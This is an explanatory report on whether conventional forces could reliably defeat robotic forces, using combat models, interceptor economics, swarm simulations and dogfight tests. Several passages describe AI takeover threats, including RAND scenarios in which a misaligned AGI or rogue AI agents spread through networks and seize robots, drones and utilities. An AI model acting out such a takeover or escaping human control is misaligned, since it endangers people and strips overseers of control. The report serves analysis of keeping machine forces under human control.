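# Whether People With Conventional Weapons Could Reliably Defeat Robotic Forces, and How Far Money and Military Strength Decide It

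## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Military planners and artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers both have reason to ask whether people with conventional weapons could defeat robotic forces. Conventional weapons are all weapons except nuclear, chemical and biological ones, from rifles to tanks and missiles. A robotic system is a machine that moves and acts in the physical world with no person aboard, whether it is steered remotely by a person or by its own software. A common intuition is that people could always destroy machines that misbehaved, because robots break and people have armies and money.

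Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic xkcd, popularized this intuition. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse* quotes his prediction that a robot revolution would end quickly because the robots would "break down or get stuck against walls". In a column on the same theme, Munroe imagined every car turning on its driver. He estimated that about ten million cars are moving at any moment and expected a heavy toll, "but not a decisive one", because drivers would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel mechanically linked to the wheels. The largest robots, those in factories, are bolted to the floor.

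A writer named Lee gave a more careful version in a discussion with readers on the website Understanding AI, which touched on Holden Karnofsky's claim that AI could defeat humanity. Lee imagined an AI that has a trillion dollars and the working capacity of a million people, and wants an army. Large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers will figure out what they are building, and some will report it. A deserted Pacific island has no port or airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concluded that somebody would notice and stop any non-state actor long before it became a global threat.

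This is a fairly strong argument against an AI that starts with nothing. But it is mostly about detection, and is little help in judging a battle with robots that already exist. One reader objected that armed forces are already working on autonomous weapons. In the same discussion, Lee accepted that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure.

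The answer matters for human control, meaning people's ability to stop, disable or redirect machine forces when they choose. Anyone who believes that soldiers would always win has less reason to fear a badly designed AI, because force remains a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter titled "We'd Lose". The book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* call it "a dicey affair" to try to contain or keep up with AIs far more capable than people. People could also lose control without a rebellion. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, described a possible future in which combat moves too fast for humans to respond.

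### Three cases

People use "robots" for three quite different opponents in this debate, and the evidence about them is very uneven.

**Enemy-operated robots** are tools of a human opponent. Armies have years of experience with them, above all in Ukraine. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides to drones. The two figures measure different things, and neither is an exact count, but they leave little doubt that robots already do much of the killing in a large war. Ukraine has also mounted a few assaults with ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles) instead of infantry. The opponent in all these cases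 is still an army of people, who can tire, run short of recruits or agree to a ceasefire.

**Hijacked civilian robots** are machines such as delivery drones, self-driving cars and household robots that an attacker takes over in large numbers. A fault shared by a whole fleet would be a milder version, with nobody directing it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes how such an attack might happen. In its scenario, robots and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while self-driving vehicles block the highways against the emergency services and autonomous locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of US container capacity. The possible attackers range from lone criminals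 to states and a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can but pursues aims its makers did not intend.

Vermeer and colleagues present all this as a possible threat, and no attack on that scale has happened. They leave out robots that an enemy state builds for war, which belong in the enemy-operated category. They worry that the machines would already be in place and would far outnumber the US federal workforce, civilian and military combined. Munroe's point about steering wheels offers little reassurance about driverless cars.

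**AI-directed forces** are autonomous machines commanded by a capable AI with aims of its own. Nobody has ever fought such a force. The nearest thing to evidence is a scenario that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times at RAND (*Infinite Potential*, 2025), with participants playing senior US security officials. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's networks and take over robots, drones, and the control systems for water and power. Many participants thought current US capabilities would not be enough. Their opinion was informed, but they formed it in a two-hour session about a fictional crisis, and *Infinite Potential* describes AGI as hypothetical.

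The cases can overlap, since a rogue AI might get its forces by hijacking civilian robots. Keeping them apart is still useful because success against a drone crew in Ukraine is weak evidence that people could defeat an opponent with no crew.

### What "reliably" means

People can clearly win some fights against machines, as when a soldier brings down a drone with a shotgun. But reliably defeating robotic forces means succeeding across many encounters against an opponent that adapts.

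If a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each attacking drone, independently of the others, then on average five drones out of 100 will get through. The chance of stopping all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Five hits may be tolerable along a long front line but not at a gas storage site, so the success rate that counts as reliable depends on how much damage the defender can absorb.

The 95% will also change over time, because the attacker learns which drones fail and changes them. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, accounts for this kind of adaptation. Its definition of "failure" includes jamming (blocking the radio or navigation signals a machine depends on), decoys and other enemy countermeasures, as well as ordinary malfunctions. Approval for an autonomous weapon does not automatically carry over to a variant of it if the expected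 countermeasures have changed substantially. The Department wrote these rules for its own robots, but the same standard seems right for weapons that people would use against robots, since a jammer that defeats this year's radios may not work on next year's.

### What force can hit

People fighting a robotic force can attack the machines themselves, the communications and operators that direct them, or the factories, power supplies and computers they depend on. The intuition about shooting robots covers only attacks on the machines.

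The weak points of enemy-operated robots are often the operators and their communication links. According to CSIS, most uncrewed systems still need a continuous connection to a person, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, they fall out of the sky or drift off course. A single strike by an FPV drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers using its onboard camera and that usually carries an explosive, takes three to six people, according to the same paper. Besides the pilot, the crew may include someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. A force that cannot hit the drone in flight may still be able to shell its crew.

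When software can replace the crew, the defender can no longer target the crew and has to destroy the machines one by one or attack what sustains them. QOSHE's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a repost of a Vox article, compares the second approach to the oldest advice in tech support, which is to turn a device off and on again. This is reasonable if people know where the computers are and can live without them. Against a hostile state, bombing factories and power stations is a familiar but slow way to fight. Hijacked civilian robots, however, run on the defender's own electricity and networks, so attacking those also harms the defender. In the RAND scenario, the AI agents had spread so far that participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

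### Degrees of autonomy

Which of these targets exist therefore depends on how much the machine relies on people. International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writers also routinely mix up the narrower categories. The Department of Defense, however, clearly distinguishes its categories by who selects the target.

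- With **remote operation**, a person elsewhere actively controls the machine. An FPV drone whose pilot steers it all the way into a truck is an example.
- With **partial autonomy**, which the directive calls "semi-autonomous", a person selects the target and software does some of the rest. A missile that homes in by itself on the tank its operator picked out is an example. The operator may also pick a group, but it has to be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks; "any tank of this model" does not qualify.
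- With **full autonomy**, the machine can select and attack targets after activation with no further human input. Some warships carry guns that detect and fire on incoming missiles by themselves, with an operator able to intervene.

Naval guns of this sort have been in service for decades, so full autonomy in this sense is neither new nor especially sophisticated. It also doesn't require a machine to have aims of its own. The gun selects targets within a task set by people, whereas an AI-directed force would also choose the task.

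It is hard to tell how far armies have gone beyond such narrow uses. CSIS claims that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that is given a goal, plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It names a Russian drone, the V2U, as the closest anyone has come. Yet later in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. The claims are compatible only if "fully autonomous" has a weaker meaning in the later passage, perhaps the directive's test of selecting and attacking a target unaided. Under either claim, people still normally operate today's robots remotely, with software helping to recognise targets and navigate.

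American policy does not rule out greater autonomy. An earlier CSIS article, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, notes that the 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop", but it did require a demanding senior review for many of them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further update within 90 days. CSIS wants the new text to cover the software that assigns targets to many machines at once, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. This matters especially for the AI-directed case because a force of simple drones could be autonomous as a whole if the software commanding them chose the targets.

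### Money and military strength

Wealth and armed strength are different advantages, although the common intuition also combines them. A financial advantage is a larger budget, a larger industry and the ability to replace losses. A military advantage consists of trained forces, suitable weapons and the organisation to use them. Lee's imaginary AI, with its trillion dollars and no army, has only the financial kind, and his argument is about how hard it would be to turn money into military strength. RAND (2026) similarly treats competition between countries over the military use of AI and over its adoption across the economy as distinct races.

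The Pentagon's recent experience shows that money and military strength do not always grow together. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and by CSIS's account the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, some 240 times as much. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, but according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a law firm's reading of the order, the command is still a concept, and the deadline for a pathway towards it is October 2027.

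Defences against drones have run into the same difficulty. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up their approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of the memo's principles is that buying or delivering a system does not count as success until operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes trained people and the right permissions. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon had to issue a "corrected copy" that November.

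Wealth can also bring burdens that a poorer or less careful opponent avoids. Losing a crewed aircraft can lead to a rescue operation that nobody would mount for a drone. After a US F-15E went down over Iran in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to CSIS. A side that is short of conventional arms may also find a cheap substitute, as Ukraine did with drones because Russia had more armour and aircraft. The Straits Times reports a growing realisation inside the Pentagon that relying on very expensive weapons is not sustainable.

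### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models of combat can show how numbers, quality and money trade off, but their results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about the two sides. Tests and exercises pit real people against real machines, usually in small numbers and under safety rules that would not apply in war. The wars of the 2020s provide a record of actual combat, nearly all of it against robots that people operated or directed. Price and production figures help establish who could build and replace machines in quantity, though not who would use them well. Statistics of past wars cover many contests between unequal sides, but none in which a machine force acted on its own. Crisis exercises show what officials would want to know and do in a scenario whose designers have already decided what the AI can do. Arguments about AI-directed forces go furthest beyond present machines,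 and there is no observed case yet to check them against.

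## Mathematical models of numbers, quality and money in combat

For more than a century, analysts have used simple equations to work out how far a larger force can make up for weaker fighters. The best known are Lanchester's laws, which relate the losses of two forces to their numbers and individual effectiveness. Frederick Lanchester proposed them in 1914, according to *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019). He meant them to describe aerial combat and tested them on Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. The equations are the same for remote-controlled and autonomous robots, so any difference between the two has to be reflected in the values an analyst enters.

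### Aimed fire: the square law

The derivation is short, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out in a form that schools could teach. Suppose H soldiers fight M robots. Each soldier destroys h robots an hour and each robot kills m soldiers an hour. If everyone can always see and shoot at an enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dM/dt = −hH and dH/dt = −mM

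Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves mM dM = hH dH. Integrating both sides gives

mM² − hH² = constant

This quantity keeps its sign throughout the battle, so if it starts positive, the soldiers reach zero first and the robots win. The fighting strength of each side is therefore the effectiveness of each of its units multiplied by the square of their number. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

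Suppose 1,000 soldiers, each twice as effective as a robot, meet 1,500 robots in the open. The soldiers' strength is 2 × 1,000² = 2,000,000 and the robots' is 1,500² = 2,250,000. The robots win with 500 left, the square root of the difference. For a draw, each soldier would have to be 2.25 times as effective as a robot. An army that faces twice its own numbers must be more than four times as effective to win, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out. At exactly four times, the two armies destroy each other.

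The soldiers can avoid this result by not fighting all the robots at once. If they fight two separate groups of 750, one after the other, the same formula predicts that they win both battles with about 660 soldiers left. MacKay draws the familiar military lesson that a commander should almost never divide a force. A side with more fighters should bring them all into contact quickly, while a side with better fighters should try to prevent that.

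### Unaimed fire: the linear law

The square law needs fighters who can find their targets. Artillery often fires into an area without seeing who is there, and it then hits more people when more people are there. Each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's:

dM/dt = −hHM and dH/dt = −mMH

Here h and m also take account of the size of the area under fire. Dividing as before gives m dM = h dH, and so

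mM − hH = constant

Strength is now effectiveness multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared. In the same battle, the soldiers' strength is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 against 1,500, so they win with 250 left.

Hand-to-hand combat also follows the linear law. If K duels are always under way, the robots lose hK an hour and the soldiers mK, however many others are waiting behind them. The same might apply where robots have to come up a staircase or through a narrow street one at a time. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) assigns the linear law to ancient combat with cold weapons and to modern indirect fire, and the square law to direct fire.

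In practice, one side may be able to aim while the other cannot. Suppose the soldiers hide in a wood and shoot at robots in the open, while the robots fire back into the trees. Robot losses follow the aimed-fire equation. Soldier losses follow dH/dt = −mM(H/H₀), where H₀ is the initial number of soldiers and the factor H/H₀ accounts for survivors becoming sparser and harder to hit. The constant quantity is ½mM² − hH₀H. With the same forces as before, the soldiers' term starts at 2,000,000 and the robots' at 1,125,000, so the soldiers win with about 440 left. This calculation is generous to the robots because it assumes that their blind fire is initially as deadly as their aimed fire was.

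So the same force can win or lose depending on which side can see the other. The result would reverse again if the robots had thermal cameras that could detect people among the trees.

MacKay adds that the square law may exaggerate the value of numbers when a small, very effective force faces a huge, weak one, because most of the larger force cannot find anybody to shoot at. Suppose 100 soldiers, each 200 times as effective as a robot, face 10,000 robots. Under the square law, the robots kill all the soldiers and lose only about 100 machines. In MacKay's version, only about 3,700 robots are left by the time half the soldiers have died. MacKay warns that the smaller force can still lose, and the remaining 50 soldiers probably would, but the robots' owner would lose far more machines than under the square law.

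### What money buys

A side with budget B and unit cost c can field B/c units. If each unit has effectiveness e, the side's strength is e(B/c)² under the square law and e(B/c) under the linear law.

Halving the unit cost doubles the number of units a given budget buys. Under the square law, this quadruples the force's strength, the same gain as making each unit four times as effective. The gain under the linear law is only equal to doubling each unit's effectiveness. A bigger budget also buys more units, so if everyone can aim, a side with twice the money can beat units that cost the same but are almost four times as effective.

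The case for large numbers of cheap robots rests on this arithmetic. An upgrade that triples a robot's price is worth buying only if it makes the robot more than nine times as effective under the square law, or more than three times as effective under the linear law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) similarly reports that a small increase in numbers can offset a lack of expertise under the square law but not under the linear law.

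A cheaper robot may be easier to destroy, which makes the soldiers more effective. If halving the price also makes each robot twice as fragile, then under the square law the robots' strength for the same budget quadruples while the soldiers' doubles, so the cheaper robot is still the better buy. Under the linear law, both sides' strength doubles and the two effects cancel.

The unit cost also has to include everything that keeps a unit fighting. FPV drones need crews, so the price of the aircraft alone is a poor guide to how many strikes a budget can buy. MacKay gives a rough idea of how much support a force might need. It is strongest with half of its units in support, if the effectiveness of fighting units is proportional to the support behind each of them. Software that replaced the crew could therefore make a force larger for the same money, even if the software flew no better than a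 person.

People can also buy robots. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force under aimed fire is its average effectiveness multiplied by the square of its total numbers. If the 1,000 soldiers add 500 robots of the same kind as the enemy's, the force's average effectiveness falls from 2 to 1.67, but its strength rises from 2,000,000 to 3,750,000, enough to comfortably beat the enemy's 1,500 robots. The formula assumes that the enemy shoots at soldiers and robots in proportion to their numbers, but a clever enemy would avoid doing so.

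### Running out of interceptors

Lanchester's equations describe fighters who keep shooting until someone stops them. A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, and the missile or drone that intercepts it is also used up, so counting shots makes more sense for these weapons.

Two terms are useful here. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to destroy one attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker:

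cost-exchange ratio = (price of an interceptor × shots per kill) ÷ price of the attacking weapon

Magazine depth is the number of shots a defender can fire before resupply.

Suppose 200 drones attack a defender with 150 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires one interceptor at each of 150 drones, it destroys 135 on average and 65 get through. When there are fewer interceptors than drones, the average number of drones that get through is n − mp, where n is the number of drones, m the number of interceptors and p the kill probability. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that no other way of allocating a single salvo does better on average. If the defender assigned the same 150 interceptors at random, it would fire two or three at some drones and none at others, and about 102 would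 get through.

Of the 65 that get through, 15 do so because an interceptor missed and 50 because the defender had run out of interceptors. Those 50 would get through even if every interceptor hit its target, so beyond a certain point better interceptors cannot make up for having too few.

Extra interceptors help much less once the defender has one for every drone. With 200 interceptors against 200 drones, 20 drones get through, and with 400, enough to fire two at each drone, two get through. The 50 interceptors that bring the total to 200 stop 45 drones, while the next 200 stop only 18. Hong's formula assumes that the defender launches every interceptor at once. A defender with time to check for misses before firing again would need about 222 shots on average to destroy all 200 drones.

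#### When a bad ratio is affordable

If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a drone and each kill takes 1.11 shots on average, the defender spends about 11 times the drone's cost to destroy it, a cost-exchange ratio of about 11. The defender can still fund this indefinitely if its air defence budget is more than 11 times the attacker's drone budget.

A defender may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Suppose the attacker launches 200 drones every month, and the defender has 900 interceptors in store and a factory that makes 50 a month. If the defender fires one interceptor at each drone, its store shrinks by 150 a month and about 20 drones get through each month. After six months the store is empty, leaving only the 50 interceptors made each month, and about 155 drones get through. A larger budget then helps only if the defender has already used it to build another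 factory or can find someone to buy interceptors from.

Whether a rich defender can afford a bad ratio depends partly on time. Money helps if the defender can expand production before its stock runs out. An attacker who expects this might launch as many drones as possible early on, although its own factories limit how many it can launch.

#### The value of the target

The ratio also leaves out the damage the drone would have done. If a drone's price is 1, an interceptor's is 10, and each drone that gets through does 50 in damage, an interceptor that prevents an average of 45 in damage is worth firing despite the bad ratio. In the example with 150 interceptors, the defender spends 1,500 on interceptors and suffers 3,250 in damage, a total of 4,750, compared with 10,000 in damage without any defence. The defender still loses far more than the 200 the attacker spent on drones.

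Targets also differ in value, so destroying the most drones may not be the best use of a limited defence. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) models this problem as a game. The city is a network of places, each with a penalty that the defender incurs if a drone strikes it. The attacking drones have limited batteries and payloads, and the defender's drones destroy them by meeting them at one of these places. The defender aims to minimise the damage, even if catching the attackers takes longer.

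On maps of 80 real cities, Mutzari and colleagues' defence plan did better than simpler rules based on earlier work. Experts supplied the values for six of the cities. The game helps the defender somewhat by assuming that each attacking drone's location is known from its first strike onwards. It also assumes that the attackers do not know where the defending drones are. The team chose drones as the defence partly because jamming the radio link is ineffective against autonomous attackers.

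### What happens when both sides spend more

The cost-exchange ratio may change with how much each side spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence often changes as both sides invest more. They object to the many definitions which imply that if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence worth $1 million, $6 million would overcome $2 million. In the cases they study most closely, extra investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

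Their simplest case is a ground invasion. The defender has to guard a whole front without knowing where the attack will come, while the attacker can concentrate its forces. Only a limited number of troops or vehicles can usefully fight at one point.

In a simple example, a front has ten points, each with room for 100 units a side, and the attacker has to outnumber the defender two to one at a point to break through. If each side has 100 units, the defender spreads them ten to a point. The attacker puts all 100 at one point, loses 20, and gets 80 through. With 200 units each, the attacker strikes at two points and gets 120 through. With 400 each, only 80 get through, and with 500 each, none do, because the defender has 50 units at each point and the attacker can fit no more than 100 there.

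Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that German forces went around in 1940, shows the same mechanism. Cost was a significant reason France did not extend the line, so doubling both sides' resources might well have favoured the defence.

Their second case is the search for unknown flaws in software, which would matter to anyone trying to hijack civilian robots. Suppose a robot's software has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. The attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools for finding flaws could therefore make hijacking easier for a while and eventually much harder. This assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which seems optimistic for robots that receive regular software updates.

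The pattern appears when four conditions hold:

- A fully covered point is safe. An attack on it achieves almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender can fire only so many at once before they get in one another's way. If both sides fire equal numbers and 10% of the attacking missiles survive, ten get through out of 100, and 100 get through out of 1,000. A warship that could survive ten hits would not survive 100. More spending by both sides therefore favours the attacker here, at every level of spending.

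Drone swarms might be different, because defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that enough defending drones could close every gap in the defence. They add that the argument matters less if guns turn out to be the main defence. They wrote in 2019, when they could still describe such attacks as speculative.

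A rich defender who has half covered a front may gain a great deal by covering the rest. But if the attacker's force is growing at the same pace as the defender's, a defender with too few drones to cover everything could spend more every year and still become less safe.

### Simulated swarms

Two papers from 2026 simulate battles between swarms in more detail. In both, no people fight, and the machines move and shoot by themselves according to fixed rules, without choosing their own goals.

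#### The critical weapon range

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) models one drone swarm flying at a valuable target while another takes off to stop it. Each drone shoots at its nearest enemy and is less likely to kill it from farther away. Only the attackers swerve around enemy drones.

That one difference can decide the battle. In a sample run with 40 identical drones on each side, the attackers got around the defenders, destroyed all of them in the chase and then destroyed the target. The advantage wasn't obvious from the rules.

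Clark and colleagues repeated the simulation with many combinations of numbers, weapon ranges and rates of fire. They then summarised the results with an effective number of attackers, meaning the actual number adjusted for how good the weapons are on each side:

effective attackers ≈ A × attackers × (attackers' rate of fire ÷ defenders' rate of fire)^0.6

The factor A depends on the ratio of the defenders' weapon range to the attackers'. When that ratio is at least about 0.6, A is roughly 5e^(−1.8 × ratio). To succeed, the defender needs about twice as many drones as there are effective attackers.

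In the simulation, the number of defenders needed depends on the ratio of firing rates to the power 0.6. This is close to the power of 0.5 that Lanchester's square law gives when the two sides are equally strong; his linear law gives a power of 1. Doubling the defenders' rate of fire in the simulation therefore cuts the number needed by only about a third.

If the defenders' weapon range falls below a certain threshold, the defence collapses and the effective size of the attacking swarm rises by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever the attackers' own range. Clark and colleagues think this is probably related to the distance at which attackers start to swerve, since defenders with shorter-ranged weapons can rarely get close enough to shoot. A defender who saved money by buying drones with a range just below the threshold might need dozens of times as many. The threshold was hard to foresee because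 the simulated chance of a kill declines smoothly with distance.

Clark and colleagues illustrate the formula with a purchasing decision. A planner expects 50 attackers with a firing rate of 1 and a range of 6, in arbitrary units, and must choose between two defending drones. Option A has a firing rate of 2 and a range of 4, while option B has a firing rate of 1 and a range of 6. By the formula, the planner needs about 99 of option A or about 83 of option B. Clark and colleagues leave the prices open, but at equal prices option B is the better buy because fewer are needed. Option A is cheaper overall only if each drone costs less than about 83% of the price of option B.

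The number of defenders needed also grew in proportion to the number of attackers, at least from 50 to 100. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, the offense-defense balance did not change with scale over that range.

Two further simulations in the paper concern communication and planning. In one, underwater robots searched an area while some were lost. Robots that could not share data needed about three times the effective numbers of those that could to cover 20% of the area, and about ten times to cover 80%. This gives some idea of how much jamming might weaken a cooperating swarm.

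In the other, defenders chase fleeing targets that do not shoot back. Eight times as many targets required about four times as many defenders with a standard algorithm, but only about twice as many with optimised flight paths. Clark and colleagues call that result preliminary and tested it with no more than 40 targets. But it suggests that better software, a kind of quality that is cheap to copy, could reduce the number of machines a side has to buy.

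#### The critical number of defenders

In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, Walton, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of defenders that would almost always save a target from 50 attackers. They calculated the best flight paths for between 1 and 70 defenders, using three approximate models because a full treatment of random losses would have been too hard to optimise directly.

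| Model | Attackers have 10% more range | Defenders have 10% more range |
|---|---|---|
| Influence fades as the chance of survival falls | 52 | 37 |
| Influence stops once survival falls to 50% | 65 | 30 |
| Influence never stops | 21 | 21 |

Walton and colleagues deliberately included an error in the last model to show its effect. Attackers in this model steer away from defenders, even those that are almost certainly destroyed. The optimiser exploits this by building a barrier out of destroyed drones, which they call "ghost herding". A planner who relied on this model would send 21 drones for a task that needs 52 or 65. The figure of 21 stayed the same when the range advantage switched sides, which is a good reason to distrust it.

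The other two models agreed much better with 200 random simulations that removed drones once they were destroyed. However, their estimates still differ by 13 defenders when the attackers have the advantage and by seven when the defenders do. A small change in weapon range also cuts the number of defenders required from 52 to 37 in one model and by more than half in the other.

Walton and colleagues say their numbers do not show how large a force a real engagement would require. They checked their approximations against a more complete simulation, but nobody has calibrated the movement and weapons in that simulation to actual drones. The results are better evidence that outcomes can change abruptly around some critical number than of what that number is.

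### How well the models fit real battles

Lanchester's laws are more than a century old, and tests of them have given mixed results. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews two much-studied battles of the Second World War. At one of them, Iwo Jima, the square law fits very well, with an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the linear law (0.903) and a logarithmic version (0.941) also fit that battle well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one of them.

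The basic laws fail for Kursk, a major tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union. Researchers tried dividing the battle into phases and giving different weights to different kinds of forces, without much success. Each side's effectiveness seemed to change from day to day, which Liang and colleagues connect with terrain and changing tactics. A model with fixed h and m leaves out both.

MacKay expects the model to fit real battles poorly, because they rarely consist of everyone shooting at everyone, and the ones with good daily records tend to be a series of smaller fights. He values the model mainly because it makes people think about the conditions of an engagement. This seems right, and it means the robots' victory with 500 survivors is not a forecast.

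Other analysts have estimated the exponent on numbers from battle data instead of assuming it. The square law sets it at 2 and the linear law at 1. MacKay reports an analysis of a range of battles that implies about 0.7. Numbers would then matter even less than under the linear law, and halving the unit cost would be worth only a 60% increase in effectiveness, compared with a fourfold increase under the square law. Different battles give very different exponents, so 0.7 is not reliable either. The case for winning with masses of cheap robots therefore depends heavily on an exponent that historians and analysts have not been able to estimate reliably.

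All those battles were between human armies. Robots that share what they see might fit the square law more closely, because more of them would have a target at any moment. This is a guess, and it could be badly wrong if the enemy jams their communications.

The equations also leave out morale. In them, both sides fight to the last, which is more realistic for machines than for people, so the model probably overstates how long the soldiers would keep fighting. In the opening example, if the soldiers retreat after losing 30% of their number, about 1,110 of the 1,500 robots are still working. Robots don't lose their nerve, but their owners may decide that a battle has become too expensive.

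The basic equations also leave out reinforcements. This is a serious omission when the question is about money, because a richer side's main advantage may be that it can replace its losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round, and they had not tested in depth whether several rounds would change the pattern.

Decoys would change the interceptor calculation. If half of the 200 drones were cheap decoys that the defender could not distinguish from real weapons, the defender would still use up 150 interceptors, while the attacker would risk only 100 real weapons.

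Adaptation is harder to include in these models. Both swarm simulations assume that the attackers swerve away from defenders, and Walton and colleagues also assume that the defender knows or can estimate how the attackers coordinate. Attackers could stop swerving if they noticed that the defenders were herding them. A human enemy might need days to discover the herding and send out new software, while an AI-directed force might do both during the battle.

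## Tests and exercises that set people against machines

Lanchester's laws and the swarm simulations take each side's effectiveness as an input. Tests can measure it directly, at least for one task at a time. The best-documented tests are contests of skill between software and an expert pilot. The software flies without help, so these are tests of autonomous machines, but the machines have no aims of their own, and people choose the task, write the rules and decide when to stop.

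### Simulated dogfights

In August 2020, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition for software that flies simulated F-16 fighters in close combat. Eight companies competed, each having spent less than a year on its program. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other seven and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot.

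The pilot, call sign "Banger", was a strong opponent. He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He never hit the aircraft flown by Heron's program. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the second-place program, from Lockheed Martin, which also won 5–0 against a graduate of the same course.

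Their account gives the rules of the simulator. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone with an aperture of two degrees, extending from the aircraft's nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) ÷ 2,500

so an aircraft did damage at the full rate at 500 feet, at half that rate at 1,750 feet and not at all at 3,000. A fight ended in a draw after 300 seconds. Falling below 1,000 feet counted as a loss.

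These rules rewarded whoever could keep the aircraft's nose pointed most precisely at the enemy. There were no missiles, and the programs did not fire their guns, since being in the right position was enough. The simulator also gave each program the exact position, speed, orientation and health of both aircraft. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event told Aviation Today (2020) that the targeting was "superhuman", but cautioned that nobody has perfect information in a real war.

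Banger's habit of following Air Force instructions also put him at a disadvantage. They tell pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart in practice fights and limit the angles at which they may fire. Heron's program did not have to follow them and exploited his habit. Its 5–0 win therefore partly reflects peacetime safety rules that a pilot might well abandon in a war.

Reaction speed probably mattered too, although less than some reports suggest. According to Pope and colleagues, programs interacted with the simulator 50 times a second, or once every 20 million nanoseconds. That is faster than a person can react, but much slower than the "nanosecond level" adjustments that Air Force Magazine credits to the program.

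DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment", but that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter.

### Flights in real fighters

DARPA and the Air Force then moved the software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. Defense One (2024) reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the aircraft first fought an F-16 flown by a person. Two safety pilots were aboard the X-62A. They never had to take control during the flights leading up to the dogfights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

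The testers first had the AI fly defensively and gradually let it attack more. Some fights began head-on, and others began with one jet at a disadvantage. The two jets often came within 2,000 feet of each other.

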